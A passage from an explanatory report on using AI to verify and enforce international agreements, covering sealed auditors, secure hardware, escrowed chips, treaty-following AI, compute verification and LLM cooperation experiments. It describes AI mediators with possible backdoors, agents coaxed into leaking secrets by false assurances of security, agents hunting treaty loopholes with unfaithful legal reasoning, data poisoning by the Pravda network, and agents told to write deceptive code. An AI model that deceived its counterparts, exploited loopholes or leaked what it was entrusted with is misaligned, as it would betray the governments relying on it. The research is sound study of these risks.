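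The auditor would also make mistakes, and erasing the data would make them hard to correct. Suppose one site in ten violates the treaty, and the auditor catches 95% of violations but wrongly accuses 5% of the sites that comply. Less than 1% of its reports of compliance would be wrong, but about a third of its accusations would be false. With the data gone, the accused state couldn't use it to prove its innocence, and the accuser couldn't show its allies any evidence. The parties could instead keep the data under encryption that only both of them together could unlock, but then a spy could try to steal it.

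*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that existing verification methods depend on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. The missile sensor met this standard, but an AI's verdict based on ten million documents doesn't unless the experts can read the documents too.

The inspected state also chooses what the auditor sees. Forethought acknowledges that it is much harder to check an institution that is manipulating its data, perhaps with AI of its own. It suggests building systems that try to detect whether their environment is real or fake. An auditor that read only the files of an official missile programme would not find a secret one. It would need cameras and instruments at the sites, and the inspected state would worry that these contained hidden transmitters.

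A sealed auditor, one that could report only whether it had found weapons work, might have helped in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear that inspectors would help his enemies find him, and such an auditor would have been less dangerous to him. But if he had doubted that it was really sealed, he would have faced the same choice as before, between proving that he was complying and staying safe.

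The Chemical Weapons Convention also suggests that a right to inspect is not always enough. It allows members to demand inspections of suspicious sites at short notice, yet as of 2021 none had done so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One possible reason is that demanding an inspection amounts to an accusation. An automated auditor that worked continuously would avoid that problem, because nobody would have to single out a suspect.

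*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers using AI auditors to verify a treaty on AI. It calls them promising and under-explored because they could review sensitive information without revealing it, but says they depend on AI becoming more capable and safer. If states need such a treaty soon, it says, simpler methods will probably be critical. It also recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites. Inspections would then put fewer secrets at risk, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security without requiring anyone to trust an AI.

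A sealed auditor should make the most new agreements possible where the evidence is already digital and the question is narrow. Banks and law firms could use one much sooner than armies, and Forethought suggests starting with legal and financial audits. It also warns that tools for confidential cooperation would help people fix prices or plan a coup.

### What the seal depends on

The most practical place to run the AI in a sealed negotiation is the trusted execution environment, the protected area of a chip described earlier. To check what is running inside, an outsider sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the code, combines it with the random number, and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware. The random number proves that the signature is new and not a copy of an earlier one. Duddu and He (2026) explain in *Trusted Model Environment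 for Private Semantic Computations* that everyone has to trust the company that made the chip, because any statement signed with its key counts as genuine. Most companies that make such chips are American, which would be awkward for a negotiation between the United States and China.

Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing each secret among environments run by different providers, so that several would have to conspire to steal it. Suppose each conspirator has a 20% chance of getting caught and faces a fixed penalty if the theft is discovered. By their formula, a secret divided among five providers is safe if it is worth less than about 10 times the penalty. With ten providers, the limit rises to about 83 times. These limits might be high enough for most inventions. But a fine would not deter a government that wanted its rival's war plans, and that government could order several providers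 in its own country to help steal them.

The AI can also leak secrets. Duddu and He found that running a model in secure hardware does not prevent this, because clever questions can get it to repeat or paraphrase information it was given. They trained a model to resist such questions and added a monitor that rewrites any answer containing sensitive information. In tests on three tasks, such as answering questions about a confidential document, very little leaked, and the model's performance on other work fell by less than six percentage points. They did not test attacks on the hardware itself, which a state's intelligence agency might try first.

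A simpler protection is to restrict the model's output to a few permitted answers. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a question and two permitted answers, "first" and "second". Whatever the model has learned, it can't reveal a bank balance with one of those words. But a treaty is much longer than one word, and a dishonest model could hide information in its wording. Even an honest deal reveals some information, as in the earlier example of A and B, where A could tell from the offer whether B was tough or weak.

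Shumailov and colleagues at Google also describe a physical version that doesn't rely on a chip's signature. The parties would X-ray the hardware and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and cut the power afterwards to wipe its memory. Two governments could do this with their own engineers present. It would be slow and expensive, but that may be acceptable because major arms treaties are negotiated so rarely.

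Cryptography can remove the need for trusted hardware. Secure multi-party computation lets two parties compute a result from their combined secrets without either seeing the other's. The guarantee of secrecy is mathematical, but the computation is slow. Duddu and He report that cryptographic methods take hundreds of seconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word). At 200 seconds per token, a 1,000-token proposal would take more than two days. Diplomats could wait that long for a treaty, but the method would be too slow for an auditor that had to read millions of pages.

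The mathematics behind the cryptography may be weaker than it seemed. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

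This matters for a sealed negotiation in two ways. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the affected algorithms include any that chips use to sign their statements. If they do, someone who knew the weakness could forge a signature and pass off an ordinary computer as a secure one. A spy can also record messages on their way into the box now and decrypt them years later, when a weakness becomes known, even if the box has been erased.

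Using the post-quantum standards from the start would avoid these particular weaknesses. A harder problem is that one side may know of a flaw that the other doesn't. The companies reported their discoveries to the US government before telling the public, and noted that laboratories outside the US are doing such research too. A government that had secretly broken the seal would want its rival to keep relying on it. As AI gets better at finding such flaws, states may become less willing to protect their most valuable secrets with any single system.

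Both sides must also accept the AI inside the box as neutral, but a mediator, like any other AI, could have a backdoor. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, would be easier to inspect. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that it would also be easier to manipulate, because each party could practise on its own copy until it found wording that tricked the model. Sending two partisan delegates instead of a mediator removes the need for a neutral AI, but erasing the conversation also prevents a government from finding out whether its delegate bargained badly. Stephenson and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance, such as a maximum price, to limit the loss from one bad negotiation. A government could similarly tell its delegate never to accept a deal worse than what the government would expect from fighting.

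### How AI mediators and negotiators have performed

The best-known AI mediator worked on problems that didn't require anyone to give up secrets. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in research published in 2024, reads a group's opinions on a political question and drafts a statement that the members might all support. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that it wrote better statements of common ground than the people hired to do the same job. Forethought takes this as evidence that AI facilitation is feasible, especially since language models have improved a lot since. But it isn't evidence that AI can mediate between rivals who gain by misleading it, because the participants had to agree on wording and didn't risk losing territory if the statement favoured someone else.

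Negotiations with private information have been harder. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention a 2017 study in which researchers trained an AI to bargain by rewarding it for good results. It reached agreement with people less often than an AI that imitated human negotiators.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) reports the most direct test of sealed negotiation. Ten language models each played an inventor's agent answering a question from a possible buyer. The agents received different information about whether their environment was secure, and each model answered 200 times. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

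| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not secure | 0.30 |
| It is secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but a check fails | 0.09 |

All ten agents revealed less when the check failed, but they were much worse at recognising safety than danger. On average, a bare assurance raised disclosure by 0.14, and adding proof raised it by only another 0.02. The effect of proof varied widely between models. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53, perhaps because the mention of a security check made it more cautious.

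Agents like these would be poor delegates. A rival could get some of them to reveal secrets just by telling them they were in a secure environment. Others would stay silent even in a real one and miss deals they should have made. None of the agents ran in secure hardware, and the check was simulated, but this probably made little difference because a model can detect where it is running only through its input. Bottazzi and Park assume that an agent will reveal more if it trusts its environment, but some models may have had other reasons for their answers. Developers have released much stronger models since the test, and training could probably improve this skill.

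Before that experiment, Bottazzi and Park had tried sealed negotiation in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances. They expected AI players to form more alliances if their plans would stay secret when talks failed. Instead, the players formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the AIs didn't understand that they could speak freely. Another possibility is that Diplomacy players learn whom to trust by comparing what others say with what they later do, and they can't make that comparison if both sides forget the conversation.

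## Binding a state through its AI systems and its assets

A sealed negotiation may produce a deal, but it doesn't make a state keep its side once that state is far stronger than its rivals. Suppose the United States seems close to building AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Its rivals might fear that it would use this advantage to end their independence. They might then attack while they still could, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States would therefore have a selfish reason to want their trust.

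In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how it could earn that trust. They leave open whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage. A state would have one only if it could keep the harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below a disastrous level, and nobody knows whether that is possible. But rivals may go to war merely because they expect a state to gain such an advantage. Knowing that private companies build American AI wouldn't reassure them much either. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system had mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

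### Promises to rivals who expect to be weaker

A rival has two reasons to doubt a promise of restraint. One, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that the threat of punishment may no longer deter a government from breaking its word. Governments keep their promises partly because they would lose votes, allies or trade if they broke them. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments could punish the United States only while it still needed something from them. Patell and Guest think a government would still have some reason to keep its promise, because it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, but that this would probably be too weak to deter it.

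The other reason is that intentions can change, which is called the type-shift problem. An election may bring in a more aggressive government, and leaders who sincerely oppose conquest may change their minds once it becomes easy. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States later destroyed it and 10 if it started a preventive war now. The rival does better to attack if it thinks the chance of later destruction is above 10%. Even if it completely trusted the current president, it would still do better to attack if it saw a 15% chance that a later one would use the advantage to destroy it.

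A state might try to prove its good intentions by accepting a large loss in advance. This can work in other disputes, when only a sincere government would accept the loss, but it fails here. Suppose a preventive war would also mean a loss of 10 for the United States, and dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid the war, but the aggressive one would accept up to 60 because it would also gain dominance. The aggressive government would therefore match any loss the restrained one would accept, and rivals couldn't tell which of the two they faced.

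A penalty that the United States would incur only if it attacked works better. If the penalty is above 50, even the aggressive government holds back, and the restrained one never incurs it. Rivals usually still can't tell which kind of government they face, but they no longer need to know. The penalty also restrains later governments, as long as none of them values dominance at more than 50.

A rival is easier to reassure if it already doubts that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then destroy it. The overall chance of destruction is 12.5%, slightly above the 10% at which attacking becomes the better choice. If the United States persuaded the rival to lower only the last estimate, to 35%, the overall chance would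 fall below 9% and the rival would do better to wait. A rival that was certain the United States would get a decisive advantage would need to be at least 90% confident of American restraint to choose waiting over attacking.

Patell and Guest consider such doubts realistic, so they think several modest measures together might prevent a war. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, so American restraint would have to last only until then. But progress in AI could remove the doubts, and rivals would then need much stronger reassurance and have less time to get it.

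### How large a penalty would have to be

In the earlier example, the rising state would have gained 1.1 by breaking an even split. A bond that it would forfeit by attacking would therefore have to exceed 1.1 to reassure a rival with no such doubts.

Suppose AI makes the future prize worth 40 instead of 4. The rising state's half would be worth 20 and fighting for the whole prize would be worth 35.5 (0.9 × 40 − 0.5), so the bond would have to exceed 15.5.

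| | Future prize of 4 | Future prize of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state keeps to an even split | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Rising state fights | 3.1 | 35.5 |
| Bond needed for an even split | above 1.1 | above 15.5 |
| Bond needed on the terms that are easiest to keep | above 0.1 | above 14.5 |

In the last row, the rising state gives up the whole present prize and just enough of the future one to make peace worthwhile for its rival. These terms almost removed the need for a bond when the future prize was 4, but they barely help when it is 40. The whole present prize is worth only 1, too little to cover the bond the rising state would still need.

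The bond must be even larger if the rising state might get it back by force. If the state had an even chance of recovering it, the bond would have to exceed 31, more than three-quarters of the future prize.

### Assets held by others, and automatic penalties

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds assets and returns them only if their owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest note that the United States could wait until it had its assets back and attack the next day. A sum that looks enormous today could also be trivial in an economy transformed by AI. To address this, the United States could add to the assets in escrow as its economy grew, or hand over things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government about to dominate the world seems unlikely to hold back for fear of losing artefacts.

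Computing chips are a better candidate. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for its own work. It would never need them back, so there would be no return date it could wait for before breaking its promise. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. To avoid that loss, the United States would have to attack its rival and capture the chips at the same time, which is harder than only attacking the rival. But chips go out of date, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones and show that it was not building up a larger stock at home.

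The host country has its own commitment problem. Once the rival had fallen, the host would gain little by destroying the chips and would anger the most powerful state in the world, so the United States might count on the host to do nothing. Conversely, the host might threaten to seize the chips to extract concessions.

An automatic penalty would take effect without a decision by the host. If sensors detected an American first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, they would trigger the locking or destruction of important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party to the deal could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and international sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.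 Governments still had to apply those sanctions, whereas a switch in a data centre would work without anyone's cooperation.

A false alarm could trigger an automatic penalty. A rival could fake the signs of an American first strike so that the penalty would cripple the United States, or the sensors could make a mistake. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 18%, and each would trigger the same penalty as a real violation. An override would reduce this danger, but the United States could also use it to escape the penalty after actually striking first. The larger the penalty, the more a government would want an override, so the bonds in the table would be especially hard to automate.

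Patell and Guest present these arrangements as speculative. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they are not sure it should.

### AI systems that refuse to help

A state could also try to make itself unable to attack, so that nobody would have to calculate the right penalty. If its advantage came from its AI systems, it could build them to refuse to use that advantage against other countries.

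The simplest way to bind a state through its AI systems is to write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers would train American AI systems to follow the specification, so they would decline, for example, to design a weapon for conquering another country.

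Such training often fails, and a government that has a model's weights can easily train the restriction out. Even a model that always refused to design weapons might discover a new material or manufacturing process that human engineers could use to build them. Patell and Guest point out that preventing this would mean banning AI from a great deal of useful research.

Legal safeguards could make it harder to remove the restriction quietly. The government could announce any such change publicly, and Congress could insist on a say before a first strike. These safeguards would need careful wording. A 2014 Senate bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week. Similar wording might not cover a first strike by AI, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

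In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose binding AI agents to a particular treaty between states. An agent would obey its government except where this would breach the treaty. Before acting, it would look for parts of its plan that might be illegal, find the relevant articles, and compare their plausible readings. If the meaning was still unclear, it could consult the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse to act if that risk was above an agreed level.

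Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that ordinary AI agents will make treaties less reliable. Some officials refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and others hold back because they fear prosecution. An AI that cared only about serving its government would do none of these things. It might even break a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its government, and other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered it to. Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which people behaved less honestly when they could delegate a task to a machine, and machines complied with requests to cheat more often than human helpers did.

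A lack of legal skill is unlikely to be the main obstacle for long. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading international law contest for students. The judges gave them average to superior scores, some almost perfect, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation.

A greater worry is that an agent loyal to its government would use the same skill to find loopholes. It might reason, for example, that treaties bind states and that it is not a state. The parties could prevent this by naming the AI systems the treaty covers and accepting responsibility for what those systems do. They would find it harder to stop a government from splitting a forbidden operation among many agents, each of which sees only a step that is legal by itself. An agent's written reasoning might not reveal the evasion, because models sometimes give legal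 arguments that were not the real basis for their conclusions.

A state could also tamper with the evidence that treaty-following agents use, by flooding the internet with false accounts of how the parties have applied a treaty. International law requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider that practice. The Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts, has used a similar tactic, producing as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. Tests found that leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least 33% of the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaty-following agents should rely only on authenticated records.

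Even if all this worked, the treaty would bind only the AI agents. A government could give a forbidden task to human officers or to an AI without the restriction. Treaty-following AI therefore only weakly constrains a state that uses a few AI agents for paperwork, but it would constrain a state much more if its armed forces could no longer operate without such agents.

### Hardware limits and weapons that can only defend

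Restrictions built into hardware would be harder to remove than restrictions trained into a model. Engineers have proposed devices called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would be part of the equipment that runs an AI and enforce agreed rules about what the AI may compute. Those rules would still apply if a government retrained the model. But somebody would have to write a rule that separates dangerous research from useful research, and the designers estimated in 2025 that the technology could take several years to develop.

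A state could also build limits into its weapons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A state armed entirely with such weapons could defend itself but not strike first. Patell and Guest note that the United States already locks its nuclear weapons electronically to prevent unauthorised launches, but those locks restrain individual officers and not the state, which holds the codes.

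An active shield has to recognise an attack, but the owner could stage a fake attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and the enemy could disguise a real attack so that the weapons stayed locked. In negotiations over the design, each side would favour a test that it secretly knew how to cheat. The shields would also have to make up most of the owner's arsenal, because otherwise the owner could strike first with its other weapons.

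A rule about location is easier to enforce. A missile could disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace, which requires only location data. But a missile with this limit can't retaliate against targets in the rival's territory, so a state that relied on nuclear retaliation could not accept the limit for all its missiles. Location rules seem better suited to air defences and other weapons that don't need to cross a border.

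### What rivals would have to check

None of these limits would reassure a rival that couldn't check them. The rival would have to know that each American AI system it had heard of had the promised restrictions, which raises all the earlier difficulties of testing an AI's loyalty. It would also have to know that the United States had no other AI systems.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state has truthfully declared how it uses its AI chips, that this use complies with the rules, that its known data centres aren't used for anything undeclared, and that it has no hidden ones. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors caught 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, it would build a hidden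 one and usually escape detection.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. AI chips could have built-in security features that let them run only approved system software and keep a signed record of their work. Separate devices could intercept the data that chips exchange, and inspectors would compare this data with the declared work. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use, and inspectors would use the measurements to estimate how much computing it had done. They would then rerun samples of the declared work and check that the total matched. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

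Each of the six sources could in principle cover all four tasks, so a state that cheated would have to defeat all six. But in 2025, determined states could probably have evaded the technical methods. States could use the human methods with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal staff.

Progress since then has been uneven. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found in April that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty were still in research and development. These include meters built into chips, off-switches, and methods of proving how a model was trained. In June, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed a way to check a whole data centre without inspecting each chip. Inspectors would record the time and a short digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the building.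 If they later had doubts, the owner would have to show that the declared work matched the fingerprints. This could expose secret work, but only in data centres the inspectors already know about.

Finding hidden data centres may be the hardest task. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied how this task changes with the size of the site, measured in H100 equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip).

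| Size of site | Power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 chips | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 chips | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Nobody had tried to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state made a serious effort at concealment, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection. They admit that they know little about how well concealment can work, and intelligence agencies may have better detection methods than public researchers.

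New chips are much easier to control than existing ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. But the world already had about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and the research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A later treaty would have to cover a larger stock of existing chips, some of which might already be hidden.

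A hidden site would not need enough chips to train a powerful model from scratch, because the state could copy the weights of a declared model to the site and train out the restrictions there. Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and they acknowledge that it might miss smaller uses of a powerful model. Dangerous work is also likely to need fewer chips as AI becomes more efficient.

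Rivals might still accept some risk of a hidden site. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 0.5% of the world's total, and a rival's own AI systems might be able to defend against whatever the site produced. The rival in the earlier example attacks if it sees more than a 10% chance of destruction. If it thought a hidden site had a 25% chance of giving the United States a decisive advantage, it could tolerate up to a 40% chance that such a site existed. But if a few thousand chips were enough for a decisive advantage, no known inspection method could reassure it.

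### Successor systems and the danger of permanent rules

AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation of AI. A rival might be satisfied that today's American models will not help to conquer it but still worry about the successors those models help to build. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each model would help to build a successor only if the successor had the same restriction and the same rule.

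Even a small failure rate would add up over successive generations of AI systems. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the restriction on intact, the restriction would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. At 99% per generation, it would have about a 90% chance. Developers now release new models several times a year, so ten generations might not take long.

To enforce the rule, a model would also need some control over its own replacement. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that most states would give AI systems so much access and authority, and warn that a model with the wrong goals could abuse it. They suggest that governments could instead certify particular models and lock them against changes. This would protect the rule, but both sides would have to certify each new model, which could slow down a state that believed it was in a race.

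A restriction that nobody can remove is dangerous in itself. Many safety researchers want developers to be able to change an AI's goals in case the original ones turn out to be wrong, and a permanent restriction conflicts with this. The same technology could lock in rules that were foolish or malicious from the start. Even a well-meant rule could have bad results. AI systems that could never help violate another country's sovereignty might refuse to help stop a government from massacring its own people.

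The treaty's tribunal could reduce this danger if its human judges could reinterpret the rules as circumstances changed. The judges could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that agents would have some guidance before a crisis. But if the judges moved too far from what the governments had agreed, the governments might withdraw, and the stronger state would no longer be bound.

The parties could also give the restriction an expiry date, which would limit the harm from a bad rule. But if rivals expected to still be much weaker when it lapsed, they would have the same reason to attack early as they had without a treaty. An expiry date is safe only if rivals expect that by then they will have caught up or reached a settlement that protects them without the restriction.

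## What experiments with AI agents have found

The schemes described above assume that AI systems could find good agreements and would accept and keep them. Researchers have started to test these assumptions by having language models play games against each other. In some games, the experimenter's software enforces any deal the players make. In others, the players can only talk, and in a few they play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in a crisis.

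### Deals that software enforces

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and had it play the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In a public goods game, three players could each add points to a pool, which grew by half before they split it equally. In a trust game, one player could invest with another, who might keep all the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each gained by slightly undercutting the other.

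When the models played a single round with no way to make a deal, the newer ones all defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. These results are weak evidence about the models' cooperative skill, because a player who wants only points should defect in these games, and a faithful delegate would do the same. But they count against the hope that AIs will cooperate just because they are intelligent.

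Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. Under repetition, the same players met repeatedly without knowing when the game would end. Under reputation, each player got new partners every round and could see how those partners had behaved before. Under mediation, players could let a mediator choose their move by a published rule, such as "cooperate if everyone has delegated to me, otherwise defect".

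With contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on what each player did. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a contract makes any defector pay the other player 1.5, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

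In two of the games, the average score rises in exact proportion to how often players cooperate, so the published scores can be converted into cooperation rates. The last two columns of the table show the share of the possible gains from cooperation that players achieved in all four games.

| Mechanism | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods | Share of gains, all games | Share of gains after selection |
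|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 36% | 10% | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

Repetition, mediation and contracts worked about equally well when there were two players, but only contracts still produced cooperation most of the time when there were three. An AI race among several states and companies is more like the three-player game.

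The models had to write the mediators and contracts themselves, vote on the proposals, and decide whether to use the winner. They were good at this. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. For most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, so a weak negotiator could benefit from a strong one's draft.

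The "selection" column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Without a mechanism, this competition drove out the more cooperative models and left everyone slightly worse off. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out the models that defected or misunderstood the rules, and cooperation became almost universal. This is encouraging if you expect competitive pressure to make AIs ruthless, but it depends on rules under which defectors earn less. Users in the simulation could also choose among only six existing models, none of them trained to get around a contract.

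Reputation did surprisingly badly, given how often people suggest that an AI could earn trust through its record. Giving the models more information about past behaviour made them cooperate less. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which people tended to give more when partners changed than when they dealt with the same person again.

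Some models were also too generous in the contracts they signed, which a government would not want in a delegate. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. The Qwen model averaged 1.78. The results varied a lot between repetitions, and the problem mostly disappeared once selection had removed the models that sometimes defected.

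### Cooperation out of habit

Models sometimes cooperate even when nobody enforces a deal. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six players 40 units, which they could contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a catastrophe would destroy everyone's savings with a probability that ranged from 0 to 100%. The players in each group were usually copies of the same model, which was one of five that companies might use to run many agents cheaply, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

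Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and paying only reduced their earnings. When Huynh and colleagues asked them separately which choice earned more, several answered correctly at each level of risk but kept paying the same amount in the game.

The instructions explain part of the contrast with *CoopEval*. They gave the players no goal of their own, called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target. When new instructions said that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models paid less at zero risk. But under those instructions, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was low and a fair share when it was high.

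Huynh and colleagues also put single models in groups with five scripted players. When the other five never contributed, the group could not reach its target, so the best response was to contribute nothing. No model did so consistently. A delegate like this would be easy to exploit, because it would keep contributing after a rival stopped.

Groups that mixed two different models were fragile. If every player contributed exactly its share until the last round, one player contributing less in that round could make the whole group miss the target. Rival states are likely to use different AIs, so a demonstration in which copies of one model cooperate is weak evidence of whether those AIs would cooperate with each other.

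### Reading each other's programs

In the theory of program equilibrium, a player reads its rival's program, so it needs to be able to understand code. In an open tournament in 2013, programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models are much better at interpreting code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave them 239 programs written by people for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were masked. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2% when a tool replaced almost every meaningful word in the code with random characters.

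That is impressive, but the models still misread about one program in eight, or one in six after the disguise. They did worse on programs that made random choices. The people who wrote these programs were also not trying to deceive a reader, as a state that planned to cheat would be. And the test covered only how a program treats a partner that always cooperates, while a rival would also want to know how it responds to a mistake or a provocation.

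In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. Each program received the opposing program's code as input, and the two played ten rounds. Each agent then saw the other's program and could write a new one, up to a total of ten programs per agent. Selfish agents were told only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents were told to mislead the opponent where that helped.

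The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against whatever their opponents had tried last time, and sometimes copied their methods. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead, but this did not help them do much better than their opponents. The selfish agents mixed attack and defence as the situation required. All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents, which lost some points to the other two types, but not many.

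Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated selection among the three types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on the starting mix. In another game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player earns 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that other player lose 2 points. Selfish agents took over in this game from almost any starting mix.

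Readable code did not reliably lead to cooperation, and it may not explain much of the cooperation that did occur. The programs examined each other's code most in the first match, then relied increasingly on the opponent's past behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, they ended up with simple strategies like tit for tat, which don't require reading the opponent's code.

### Strategies in plain language

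In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced programs with strategies written as short documents in ordinary English. In each round one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or takes them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides which choice the dictator's strategy requires. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself.

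The winning strategy, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it. A strategy that takes from defectors and from anyone who shares with defectors came second by a tiny margin. A strategy that always shared finished eighth of the nine, and one that always took everything came last. Glass used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, then repeated the test with two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78.

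That level of agreement suggests that language models can apply a conditional promise written in words, which would make such promises far more flexible than ones written in code. But the nine documents were short, and none was designed to mislead. When two copies of Mirror meet, sharing and taking are both consistent answers, because each copy does whatever the other does. Glass attributes the choice of sharing to the judge and not to the strategy, so the two players depend on a judge that favors sharing when both answers are consistent.

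The scoring also favours cooperation. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so a dictator who shares loses about 0.68 points while the recipient gains 3.43. A player who receives one share therefore recovers what they lost by sharing five times with players who gave nothing back, whereas in an arms race, trusting the wrong rival even once could be fatal.

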